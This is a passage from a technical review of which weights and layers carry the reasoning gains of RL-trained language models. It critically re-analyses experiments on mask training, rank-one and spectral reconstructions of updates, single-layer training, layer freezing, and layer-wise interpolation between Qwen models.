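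It is much less clear that imitating a teacher causes the difference. On-policy distillation also imitates a teacher, yet its updates are much closer to those of RLVR. At the same learning rate, training on the teacher's text doesn't produce denser updates than training on the student's text, at least in small models with short answers.

In practice, though, the training method limits which learning rates developers can use. GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005 in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, and above 0.000001 in Rajani and colleagues' runs. Fine-tuning stays stable at much higher rates and often benefits from them. Sparse updates may therefore be typical of reinforcement learning because it requires small steps, even if neither its reward nor the text it trains on makes them sparse.

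None of this shows that distillation itself spreads changes across more layers. To test that, researchers would need to fine-tune a model on long reasoning traces at a learning rate at which reinforcement learning is also stable, run both methods for the same number of steps, and compare the changes layer by layer in float32. If both methods distributed their changes across the layers in the same way, any remaining difference would be in the size of the changes.

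## Which part of the weight change carries the reasoning gain

A small part of the weight change from reinforcement learning is often enough to reproduce nearly all of the reasoning gain. Some researchers have shown this by repeating the training with most weights frozen, and others by keeping only a few directions of each matrix's update. Both methods reduce the update within each matrix but leave some of it in every layer, so they test how compact the useful change can be, not which layers contain it.

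### Training only the weights that changed

Mask training takes two runs. After an ordinary first run, researchers record which weights changed. They then go back to the starting model and repeat the training with the same data and settings, but let only those weights move. If $m_i$ is 1 for a weight that changed in the first run and 0 for any other, each step replaces the gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ with

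$$m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Mukherjee and colleagues did this with PRIME. The masked run scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and the full run scored 69.8%. The difference is 12 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance, but masking did not lower the score.

The two models also ended up with similar weights, with 90.5% agreeing to within 0.00001 and all agreeing to within 0.0001. Both figures overstate the similarity. Frozen weights agree almost by construction. If the mask covered about 20% of the weights, the share that changed in the tracked PRIME run, then nearly half of the weights that were free to move differed by more than 0.00001. The looser threshold is a weak test because reinforcement learning seldom moves a weight that far. By the same threshold, Yu and colleagues count 94% of DeepScaleR's weights as unchanged from its starting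 model.

Yu and colleagues added an important control, a random mask with the same number of trainable weights. They used on-policy distillation to train R1-Qwen on mathematics and a vision-language model on geometry problems with images. The table gives the best accuracy each run reached.

| Weights allowed to change | R1-Qwen, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Vision-language model, geometry |
|---|---|---|
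| All | 35.52% | 55.72% |
| Those that changed in the full run | 35.10% | 54.24% |
| Equally many, chosen at random | 32.92% | 52.30% |

Even the random mask recovered about 70% of the gain, compared with about 95% for the learned mask. These shares are measured from R1-Qwen's average score of 26.8% on the two competitions before this training. That score comes from a separate evaluation that allowed longer answers, which probably raised it, so the random mask's real share may be higher.

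The learned mask did better than the random one in both settings, though Yu and colleagues drew only one random mask for each. Rounding could explain part of the difference, since the learned mask tends to select small weights, whose changes show up sooner in bfloat16. When Zhu and colleagues trained only a random 74% of the weights, the result was also within two points of full training.

So the choice of weights matters somewhat, but a learned mask isn't necessary, because many other sets of weights also work. A stricter test would be to train only the weights that the first run left unchanged.

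### Keeping one direction per matrix

The other approach needs no second training run. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split each matrix's update into its singular directions, kept only the strongest, and enlarged it until it had the same norm as the whole update. With $u_1$ and $v_1$ for the output and input patterns of that direction, the new update is

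$$\widehat{\Delta W} = \|\Delta W\|_F\, u_1 v_1^\top.$$

They added it to the starting matrix and tested the resulting model. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the result reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy. This is a ratio of accuracies, although the paper also describes it as a share of the gain. If training had raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, a ratio of 99.17% would mean a score of 89.3%, or about 93% of the gain.

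Other training methods gave very different results. The next table shows MATH-500 accuracy as a percentage of the fully trained model's, along with the average norm of the update. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Training | Update norm | One direction | Top 1% | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 0.79 | 62% | 72% | 88% | 93% |
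| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 56% | 65% | 80% | 89% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 3% | 3% | 12% | 47% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 2% | 3% | 4% | 23% |

Cai and colleagues say the contrast arises because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and limits how far the model can drift. But ranking the methods from smallest to largest update gives the same order. The learning rate was again ten times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. Putting the whole norm of a large update into one direction could wreck a model, whichever method produced the update.

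Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because the offline-distilled model reached only 23% even with 90% of the directions kept, which leaves very little to rescale. The remaining directions may no longer fit the rest of the network. Shao and Wu likewise found that copying only some of a distilled model's matrices could reduce its score to zero.

Yu and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with supervised fine-tuning, a better-matched pair than reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. They kept the top 1% of directions in the updates of their two DeepScaleR students (16 for most matrices and three for the small key and value matrices) and restored the original norm.

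| | Start | Full update | Top 1% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| On-policy distillation, AIME 2025 | 24.4% | 27.1% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning, AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 38.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning, AIME 2025 | 24.4% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

The fine-tuned model lost its gain and fell far below the starting model. Here too, the fine-tuning update was 17 times as large. Update size also fits the two studies' disagreement about on-policy distillation. Cai and colleagues' distilled model had moved more than 100 times as far as their DAPO model, and the top 1% of its directions fell well short of reproducing its gain. Yu and colleagues' distilled model had moved less far than DeepScaleR, and its top 1% was enough. Fine-tuning at a much lower learning rate and then repeating the reconstruction would help separate the effect of update size from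 that of the training method.

### What the leading direction does

When Cai and colleagues tested other directions one at a time, several with large singular values also improved reasoning considerably, though less than the strongest direction did.

The starting model came close to the accuracy of full training when it continued from the first 20 tokens, roughly a sentence, of an answer written by the one-direction model. Much of the gain in these experiments may therefore come from beginning an answer in a way that leads into careful reasoning the model could already do. Learning to begin answers this way might need very little capacity in the weights, and the one-direction result may not carry over to training that teaches a model something it could not do before.

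Keeping one direction can also lower scores outside mathematics. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) applied the same reconstruction to five trained models. Scores for general knowledge and safety fell in four of them. The fifth had been trained with two stages of supervised fine-tuning as well as GRPO.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions preserve the model's other abilities, but their results for Qwen2.5-7B-R1 don't quite fit this. The enlarged direction probably does some damage of its own. On a safety benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-R1 scored 77.4% and its one-direction version 73.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model it was built on, scored 78.3% without any of those directions. The one-direction version also scored lowest of the three on instruction following and on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.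 If discarding directions were the only problem, it should not have scored below its starting model on these tests. It did score higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a second general-knowledge benchmark.

### How a full-rank update can depend on one direction

Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from reinforcement learning have nearly the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with the claim that one direction is enough, but not because the leading direction holds nearly all of the update.

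Take a 1,536 × 1,536 update with one singular value of 10 and 1,535 singular values of 1. None is zero, so the rank is full. The squared values sum to $100 + 1{,}535 = 1{,}635$, and the leading direction accounts for 100 of that. The measurements for DeepScaleR, which are medians over its matrices, are very close:

| | Example | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank, share of maximum | 100% | 100% |
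| Energy in the leading direction | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Stable rank | 16.4 | 16.1 |

The leading direction is ten times as strong as any other, but it holds only about 6% of the energy and a quarter of the norm ($10/\sqrt{1{,}635}$). Cai and colleagues' rescaling would enlarge it about fourfold. In their tests, accuracy rose quickly as they enlarged the direction, then levelled off when its norm reached around 70% of the full update's. The claim that "one direction suffices" therefore applies to the direction after it is enlarged, not at the size training gave it.

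Energy measures only how far the weights moved. A direction with 6% of the energy can account for most of the reasoning gain if it helps on most problems while the 1,535 weaker directions help on some and hurt on others.

Ye and colleagues explain why such a direction might form. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the rank-one matrix $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the weight matrix's input and $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to its output. When similar pairs of $\delta$ and $x$ recur across many tokens, their gradients add up in one direction, while the remaining gradients spread thinly over other directions. The same algebra applies to supervised fine-tuning, so it can't explain why the methods differ.

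"Rank-1" has another meaning in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They flattened a matrix's update at each training step into a row, stacked the rows, and took the leading direction of the stack. That direction is a fixed pattern of change for the whole matrix, and the pattern can have full rank. They found that training moves along it at a nearly constant rate. Extrapolating linearly from the first 15% of a run, they reached 71.6% on the MATH benchmark with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 71.5% for the full run. This is evidence that the weights follow a nearly straight path, but each matrix's update could still have high rank.

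### Spectral rewiring

Another question is whether the useful part of an update runs along directions that the starting matrix already uses strongly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, took the $k$ strongest directions of the update, $\Delta W_k$, and projected them onto the $k$ strongest directions of the starting matrix. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ hold the output and input patterns of those directions, then

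$$M = U^\top \Delta W_k V, \qquad \Delta W^* = U M V^\top.$$

The entry of $M$ in row $i$ and column $j$ gives how strongly input pattern $j$ now feeds output pattern $i$. The starting matrix connects each input pattern only to its own output pattern, so entries off the diagonal are new connections, hence "rewiring". They report the smallest share of directions that preserved the full model's accuracy:

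| Trained model | Directions kept | AIME 2024: start, full, rebuilt | AIME 2025: start, full, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion) | 1% | 31.7%, 40.3%, 40.2% | 24.0%, 29.6%, 29.0% |
| POLARIS (4 billion) | 10% | 72.5%, 78.8%, 78.0% | 63.4%, 75.2%, 72.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1% | 74.5%, 79.6%, 78.9% | 70.8%, 75.8%, 75.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 30% | 22.1%, 50.2%, 49.0% | 19.6%, 36.9%, 36.6% |

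For DeepScaleR, all the matrices $M$ together hold 9 million numbers, or 0.58% of the model's size. The useful change is not always this compact, since the one model trained directly from a base model needed 30% of the directions. The rebuilt version of JustRL kept a little over half of the gain, scoring about 43% on AIME 2024 against 52% for the full model. JustRL's weights had also moved much further from R1-Qwen than DeepScaleR's had.

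The controls only partly support the idea that the starting matrix's directions are special. Keeping 1% of DeepScaleR's update gave about the same average accuracy with or without the projection. The projection helped mainly when the model had many attempts at each problem. With 256 attempts, the model solved 26 of the 30 AIME problems with the projection, compared with 25 without it.

Projecting the update onto random directions gave a score of 36.7%, which keeps more than half of the gain. This is puzzling because random directions making up 1% of each side of a matrix should retain only about 0.01% of an update's energy, unless Zhang and colleagues also rescaled that version. Keeping only the diagonal of $M$ gave 30.7%, slightly below the starting model, and keeping only the off-diagonal entries gave 38.5%.

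Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid principal weights, which seems to conflict with the projection result. Both can be true, because Zhu and colleagues counted changes across the whole update, most of which the projection discards.

A rebuilt update changes nearly every weight in a matrix by a tiny amount. Zhang and colleagues stored their smaller models in a 16-bit format with finer spacing than bfloat16 so that rounding would not disturb these changes. Mask training, by contrast, changes a minority of the weights and leaves the rest exactly as they were. Both kinds of update can reproduce most of the gain, so neither can be the only place where the gain is stored.

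### One direction in every layer

None of these studies selected layers by depth, keeping the reduced update in some and removing it from the rest. Yu and colleagues rebuilt all 196 attention and feed-forward matrices of R1-Qwen, seven in each of its 28 layers, and spread their random masks over the whole model. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt only the attention matrices in one version and only the feed-forward matrices in another. Both versions covered every layer, and both performed worse than the full model.

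Cai and colleagues came closest to testing where in the model the reasoning gain is located. For each matrix, they measured how well the path of its leading direction during training predicted the model's accuracy. They ranked the matrices by this fit and restored about a third of them at a time. Accuracy fell as they moved down the ranking. Feed-forward matrices in the middle and late layers tended to rank highest.

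This is only a weak hint about depth. Each group mixed matrices from different layers, so the experiment can't separate depth from matrix type. A direction can also rank high just because it drifts steadily while accuracy happens to be rising. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* found more concentrated updates in middle-to-late layers, which is a similarly weak hint.

A model rebuilt from one direction per matrix has a very simple change, but that change is still spread across every layer, like update B in the four-layer example. Restoring the leading directions in only the early, middle or late third of the layers would directly test whether that third carries the gain, and would need no training. A failure to recover the gain would be hard to interpret, though, because the original run adjusted all the layers together, and the changes in one third may not work without the changes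 in the others.

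## Training with most layers frozen

Training a single layer with reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy nearly as much as training all of them. The layers that do best alone are often in the middle of the stack, but training any one of several layers can produce most of the gain. These experiments therefore show which layers can improve accuracy when trained alone, and those may not be the layers that matter most when all are trained together. Experiments that freeze one third of the layers and train the rest have not made it clearer which layers matter most.

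### One layer at a time

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families on mathematics, coding and agent tasks. They used GRPO and two variants of it. Dr. GRPO drops some of GRPO's normalisation, and GiGPO also scores an agent's individual steps.

If $S_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the score before training, $S_{\mathrm{full}}$ the score after full training and $S_\ell$ the score after training only layer $\ell$, that layer's contribution is

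$$c_\ell = \frac{S_\ell - S_{\mathrm{base}}}{S_{\mathrm{full}} - S_{\mathrm{base}}}.$$

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems before training and 70% after full training. If training layer 14 alone brings it to 67%, that layer's contribution is 27/30, or 0.9. If training layer 2 alone brings it to 52%, the contribution is 12/30, or 0.4. If training some other layer alone brought it to 73%, the contribution would be 33/30, or 1.1.

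The best single layers to train were clustered in the middle of the network. Training just one of them recovered most of the gain from training all layers and sometimes exceeded it, while layers near the input and output contributed substantially less. The ranking of layers was strongly correlated across datasets, tasks, algorithms and the two model families, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a few runs.

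The same layers do best on mathematics, code and agent tasks, so the ranking may reflect a general effect of training at different depths rather than anything specific to reasoning. A middle layer, for example, receives vectors that already combine information from much of the prompt, and many later layers can still build on its output. Both model families come from the same developer, so layers in other families might rank differently.

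### Contributions are not shares

Each layer's contribution comes from a separate run, so the contributions don't have to add up to 1, and a contribution of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the gain is located in that layer. If ten layers each had a contribution of 0.9, the total would be 9, which would show that the ten layers are largely interchangeable. The low contributions at the two ends are more useful evidence about depth, because they show that some layers are worse places to train than others.

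The ratio also depends on how well the full run went. If a better learning rate had brought the fully trained model in the example to 76% instead of 70%, layer 14's contribution would be 0.75 instead of 0.9, and the contribution of the layer that beat full training would be 0.92 instead of 1.1. A contribution above 1 may therefore mean that the full run was poorly tuned.

A fair comparison between training one layer and training the whole model needs a separate search for the best learning rate for each. Adam moves every trained weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the norm of the step grows with the square root of the number of trained weights. In a model with 36 equally large layers, a step that changes one layer has a sixth of the norm of a step that changes them all. The best rate is therefore probably higher for one layer than for the whole model, and using the same rate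 for both could favour either side.

In *The authors have some inconsistencies with training token length…*, an anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News suggested that most errors in the one-layer study were probably answers cut off at a limit of about 3,000 tokens. The commenter gave no evidence. If so, much of the gain could come from learning to finish in time, which might take a much smaller change than learning to reason better. Testing the same models with a longer limit would show whether the one-layer result still holds.

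### Steering vectors and robot layers

Even a change much smaller than a whole layer can produce a large gain. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze all a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to one layer's output at every token. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the results on six mathematics benchmarks.

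Vectors in most layers improved accuracy. In the Qwen model, a vector in the last layer closed over half of the gap between the base model and full training, which would give that layer a contribution score above 0.5. But the vector worked mainly by making the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any training, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The last-layer vector had much less effect in the Llama model.

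The other layers of the Qwen model were closer to interchangeable. Sinii and colleagues found that adding a vector at any layer except the last caused a similar average shift in the model's final vector, with a cosine of at least 0.75 between the shifts from any two of these layers. But the layers seem to produce that shift in different ways, because the effect of an early vector became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers as it passed through the model.

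How well training works at each depth can also depend on the kind of change a layer is allowed to make. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) froze all but one layer and trained it to imitate a teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning. Training the layer's own weights or a LoRA adapter worked at every depth they tested. A fixed steering vector worked well in early and middle layers but poorly near the output. The gradients in early and late layers were of similar size, so a weak training signal can't explain the difference. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved results at all four late-layer positions they tried.

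This fits poorly with the low contributions that Zhang and colleagues found for layers near the output. One possible reason is that the teacher's token-by-token signal helps the less favourable layers most.

Robot models also have interchangeable layers, but the best ones are late rather than in the middle. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its main model, π0.5, has 18 layers that process images and language and another 18, the "action expert", that produce the movements. On five simulated tasks, training one layer of the action expert gave success rates comparable to full training. Several layers did about equally well, particularly the 14th to 17th.

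On one task, training a single action layer gave a final success rate between 88.0% and 95.3%, depending on the layer. Training a single image or language layer gave a much wider range, from 48.7% to 92.9%. In a second model, GR00T-N1.6, training one action layer did substantially better than full training on one of the tasks, so full training is not always an upper limit.

These tasks involve no written reasoning. Along with the single layer, every run trained a critic and a small network that edits the proposed actions. But when Jia and colleagues switched off the critic and the editing network in π0.5, the model with one trained layer had still improved on all five tasks.

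### Update sizes in vision-language models

Xirui Li, Ming Li and Tianyi Zhou make the strongest claim that reinforcement learning works through particular layers. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, they conclude that changes in the middle and late layers can be transferred to other models and are necessary for the gains.

For each of three families of vision-language models (OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1), the study compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with the model that reinforcement learning produced from it. The study divided the 28 language layers into the first ten, the next nine and the last nine.

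The Frobenius norm of the update was highest in the middle layers for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas in most language models it is flat across layers. In the middle and late layers, the updates from reinforcement learning were concentrated in fewer directions than those from fine-tuning.

It is not entirely clear which weights Li and colleagues subtracted to get these differences. The paper's formula subtracts those of the "base" model, which elsewhere in the paper means the model before fine-tuning. If they used that model for both stages, the profile for reinforcement learning also contains the fine-tuning update, which is usually much larger. But the two stages' singular values differ clearly, which suggests that they subtracted the fine-tuned weights for the reinforcement learning stage. Either way, the peak appears under both methods, like the one in OLMo-2, so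 it doesn't help distinguish the methods.

They also found that after reinforcement learning, the reasoning tokens attended more to the image in the middle and late layers. Changes in earlier layers could be the cause, since in Jia and colleagues' experiments, training one layer changed how later, frozen layers distributed their attention.

Two further tests examined what the layers do before any of this training. Swapping the internal vectors of one image for those of another affected the model's answers mainly when applied to the early and middle layers. Skipping one layer at a time hurt mathematics performance most when the skipped layer was a late one, but the model could write only 128 tokens per answer, far too few for a long chain of thought.

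### Transplanting a third of the layers

Li and colleagues then copied every combination of early, middle and late layers from each reinforcement-learning model into its fine-tuned predecessor. The table gives accuracy on text-only mathematics problems from MATH-500.

| Layers from the reinforcement-learning model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 78% | 60% | 81% |
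| Early | 73% | 79% | 85% |
| Middle | 80% | 56% | 86% |
| Late | 73% | 64% | 84% |
| Early and middle | 78% | 64% | 84% |
| Early and late | 73% | 72% | 88% |
| Middle and late | 81% | 61% | 85% |
| All (reinforcement-learning model) | 78% | 62% | 88% |

In two of the three families, reinforcement learning produced hardly any gain to attribute to particular layers. OpenMMReasoner's score stayed at 78%, and MMR1's rose by two points. Only ReVisual-R1 improved sizeably, by seven points, and training each third of its layers alone recovered three to five of them. These partial gains add up to 12 points, more than the full seven, so they can't be shares of the total.

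Moving only the early layers produced the largest improvement, raising MMR1 from 60% to 79%, which is 17 points above the model they came from. Moving the middle layers as well reduced the score to 64%. The source model had improved by only two points, so the 19-point gain must come from an interaction between the two sets of weights. The same transplant lowered OpenMMReasoner's score by five points.

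Li and colleagues base their conclusion on consistency instead. They also measured how often a model solved the same problem both from its image and from a written description, with a black image replacing the original. Only transplanting the middle and late layers together improved both this score and the mathematics score in all three families. But transplanting the early and middle layers together lowered neither score in any family, and it gained an average of 3.5 points across the six comparisons, against 3.3 for the middle and late layers.

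Such differences may be too small to interpret. Li and colleagues do not state how many problems they used, but every mathematics score in the paper is a whole percentage. Scores on all 500 problems could be any multiple of 0.2%, so they probably either tested 100 problems or rounded the results. With 100 problems, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points, which is larger than any of the three gains behind the claim about mathematics (3, 1 and 4 points).

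### Freezing a third of the layers

Li and colleagues repeated OpenMMReasoner's reinforcement learning three times, each time with one third of the layers frozen, to test whether the middle and late layers are necessary. In the table, "image and text" is the score for answering correctly both from the image and from the description. "Vision" counts questions that the model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black image. The last three columns are benchmarks of visual mathematics and reasoning.

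| Model | Mathematics | Image and text | Vision | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26 | 21 | 34 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| Released model, all layers trained | 34 | 29 | 33 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| Early layers frozen | 36 | 31 | 35 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| Middle layers frozen | 38 | 29 | 25 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Late layers frozen | 34 | 27 | 30 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

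When Li and colleagues froze the late layers, the mathematics score still rose from 26 to 34, as high as in the released model. The model also kept six of the eight points gained on the image-and-text measure and most of the small gain on MathVista. These results contradict their claim that freezing the late layers "eliminates improvements in both fine-grained and benchmark metrics". MathVerse fell below its starting value, but it did so in all three frozen runs, and it fell furthest when the early layers were frozen.

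The middle layers, where the updates were largest, don't seem necessary for mathematics either. Freezing them gave the highest mathematics score, although the vision score fell by nine points. The table supports only one part of the claim fairly well, that the early layers matter less, since freezing them gave the best result on four of the six measures.

The comparison has other problems. The frozen runs used one prompt per batch, four sampled answers per prompt and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, chosen to fit the available memory. The fully trained model in the table appears to be the released one, which its developers trained with their own settings. A full run at the reduced settings would be a better baseline. The same fine-tuned model also scores 26 here but 78 in the transplant experiment, on what should be the same kind of problem, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

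Even a well-controlled freezing experiment measures how well training works without updating certain layers. This may differ from what those layers do in ordinary training, because the remaining layers can adapt to compensate for the frozen ones. Such adaptation may also be why OLMo-2 kept its MATH-500 score when Rajani and colleagues froze some of its later feed-forward matrices.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a similar experiment that blocked certain directions of weight change instead of freezing layers. In three GRPO runs on Qwen3-0.6B, 40 steps of ordinary training raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 44.0% to 70.4%. With a chosen set of directions blocked, accuracy still reached 59.6%, or 59% of the gain. Answers became four to five times as long after ordinary training and about two to four times as long with the directions blocked. The model could therefore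 learn much of the new behaviour, including part of the shift to longer answers, by changing its weights in other directions. The loss in accuracy shows only what those other directions could not make up for, so the blocked directions may have contributed more than that in ordinary training.

### Flat profiles and unequal contributions

Most depth profiles of language models show that reinforcement learning changes all layers by similar amounts, but Zhang and colleagues found that layers contribute very unequally. Both can be true because a depth profile measures how much each layer's weights change when all layers are trained together, while a layer's contribution measures how much the model improves when only that layer is trained.

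A simplified model with three layers shows how this works. In this model, each layer's effect on accuracy is proportional to the distance its weights move, and no run can exceed the full gain.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved when all layers train | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain per unit of distance | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of the gain when all layers train | 20% | 50% | 30% |
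| Contribution if trained alone to distance 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Contribution if trained alone to distance 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The depth profile is flat because all three layers move equally far, but the middle layer is the most useful. It provides half of the gain when all the layers train, and training it alone to distance 2 recovers the full gain. If each one-layer run continues to distance 5, every layer recovers the full gain and the ranking disappears. Measured contributions can therefore depend on the learning rate and the length of training. Real layers also interact, so their effects won't add up as they do here.

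Gradient measurements are consistent with this. *Gradient-Based LoRA Rank Allocation Under GRPO* (Sawant, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K and found that the largest layer gradient was only 2.17 times the smallest. Adam evens out even that difference. Giving larger adapters to the layers with larger gradients produced 70.0% accuracy, compared with 74.5% when every layer had an adapter of the same size. Both setups trained the same total number of weights, so gradient size was a poor guide to how much capacity a layer needed.

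The size of an update can be just as misleading. *Learning to Foresee* (2026), which compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, reports larger updates in the layers near the input and output, but interventions on the middle layers gave the largest gains in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also found the middle layers most useful. In the vision-language models, however, the middle layers had the largest updates, so their usefulness does not seem to depend on their changing the most.

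The one-layer runs are evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' inference that a model has to update all its layers to behave like the fully trained one. Training a single layer can be enough to match the fully trained model's accuracy, though two models with the same score may still reason differently. One-layer runs also don't measure how much each layer contributes when all of them train together. To measure that, researchers have to start from the fully trained model and return some of its layers to their original weights.

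## Swapping and blending layers between finished models

Researchers blended two Qwen models, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. Blending any single third of the layers was not enough to make the resulting model reason reliably. Blending the last two thirds was enough to produce the visible format of reasoning, but also blending the first third made the model much more accurate. The layers that matter most differ between pairs of models, and in some pairs early layers matter more than late ones.

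These experiments combine the weights of finished models, usually without further training. Without it, the other layers can't adapt to the change, whereas they can when researchers freeze part of a model and train the rest. But transplanted layers may not fit the layers around them, and the resulting damage is easy to mistake for evidence about where reasoning is located.

### Blending a range of layers

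Interpolation takes a weighted average of two models with the same architecture. Let $\theta^{T}_{\ell}$ and $\theta^{I}_{\ell}$ be the weights of layer $\ell$ in the reasoning model and the direct-answer model, and let $S$ be the set of layers to blend. Then

$$\theta_{\ell} = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\theta^{T}_{\ell} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta^{I}_{\ell} & \text{if } \ell \in S,\\ \theta^{I}_{\ell} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

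At $\lambda = 1$, blending copies the reasoning model's layers. At $\lambda = 0.8$, a weight of 0.10 in the direct-answer model and 0.20 in the reasoning model becomes 0.18.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, blended Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which answers directly, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which writes a long chain of thought first. They measured the thinking ratio, the share of responses that contain the token closing a thinking section. When they blended all the weights, the ratio on AIME 2025 (30 problems, 64 answers to each) jumped from 1% with a coefficient of 0.4 on the Thinking model to 60% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.6. At 0.8, the blend matched the Thinking model's accuracy with 23% fewer tokens.

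They then kept the coefficient at 0.8 but blended only some of the 36 layers (numbered from 0), leaving the rest as they were in Instruct.

| Layers blended | Thinking ratio | Mean accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct) | 0% | 46.6% | 15,097 |
| 0–11 | 0% | 42.5% | 32,151 |
| 12–23 | 10.6% | 54.7% | 20,679 |
| 24–35 | 31.2% | 51.4% | 14,987 |
| 0–23 | 48.1% | 59.1% | 18,044 |
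| 12–35 | 100% | 69.5% | 13,159 |
| All | about 100% | 80.5% | 17,574 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the middle and later layers hold most of the reasoning pattern. With only the last third of the layers blended, almost a third of the responses contained the closing token, so their claim that no single third produces any thinking behaviour is too strong.

The effect of blending one third of the layers depends on which other thirds are blended. Compared with Instruct, blending the first, middle and last thirds separately changed accuracy by −4.1, +8.1 and +4.8 points, a total of 8.8, while blending all three together gained 33.9. The first third lowers accuracy on its own but adds 11 points when the other two are already blended. The last third adds 4.8 points on its own and 21.4 when the first two are already blended.

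Much of this could happen even if every layer mattered equally, because whole-model blends improve faster once the blend passes about 0.4. Those at 0.2 and 0.4 scored 52.2% and 55.8%, while those at 0.5 and 0.6 scored 62.5% and 71.0%. If the weight difference is spread evenly across the layers, blending one third of them at 0.8 applies as much of the difference as blending the whole model at about 0.27, and blending two thirds applies as much as a whole-model blend at about 0.53. The single thirds averaged 49.5% and the two-thirds blends 64.3%, so the amount of blending accounts for most of the rise.

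Depth still matters when the number of blended layers is the same. Blending layers 12–35 gave 10 points more accuracy than blending layers 0–23, and twice the thinking ratio. But the 0–23 blend solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once in 64 attempts, as many as the full blend and one more than the 12–35 blend. Adding the last third of the layers to the first two thirds therefore made the model more reliable without increasing the number of problems it could solve.

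The table does not include a blend of the first and last thirds. If that blend also had a thinking ratio near 100%, the middle third would not be necessary for the format. If the ratio stayed near 31%, the late layers would depend on the middle ones.

The 11-point gain from the first third is also uncertain because some of it may come from weights outside the layers. The results for "all" layers are identical to those of the whole-model blend, which probably included the final normalisation and the matrix that serves as both embedding and output head.

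### What the closing token measures

The thinking ratio is a narrow measure of reasoning. In one response, a whole-model blend at 0.4 considered the question at length in the Thinking model's usual style. It then wrote a marker that opens a tool call in place of the closing token, and gave its answer. The thinking ratio counts this as a response without thinking.

Counting the closing token also misses responses that never finish their reasoning. These may have been common when only layers 0–11 were blended, since the outputs became twice as long and none contained the closing token. Counting the opening token wouldn't help because, as *RAIN-Merging* (2026) notes, the prompt already supplies it for DeepSeek-R1 family models.

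Average length combines how often a model reasons with how long it reasons when it does, according to *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026). About half of the responses from the 0–23 blend contained the closing token, so the average of 18,044 tokens may not describe either half well.

The two Qwen models are also related products, not a single model before and after reinforcement learning. By Wu and colleagues' measure, their weights differ less than half as much from each other as either model's do from the base model's, so they probably share much of their later training. The difference between them includes the changes that taught Instruct to answer directly. Blending the late layers might therefore bring back the closing token partly by weakening that tendency, without adding any ability to reason.

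Accuracy also depends on which model is blended with Thinking. When Wu and colleagues used the base model instead of Instruct, again at 0.8, the thinking ratio was still 100% but accuracy was only 67.7%.

### Feed-forward and attention weights

The type of matrix affected the thinking ratio even more clearly than depth did. When Wu and colleagues repeated the full blend without the feed-forward matrices, the ratio fell from nearly 100% to 0.7%. When they left out the attention matrices instead, the ratio stayed at 99.9%, though accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5%.

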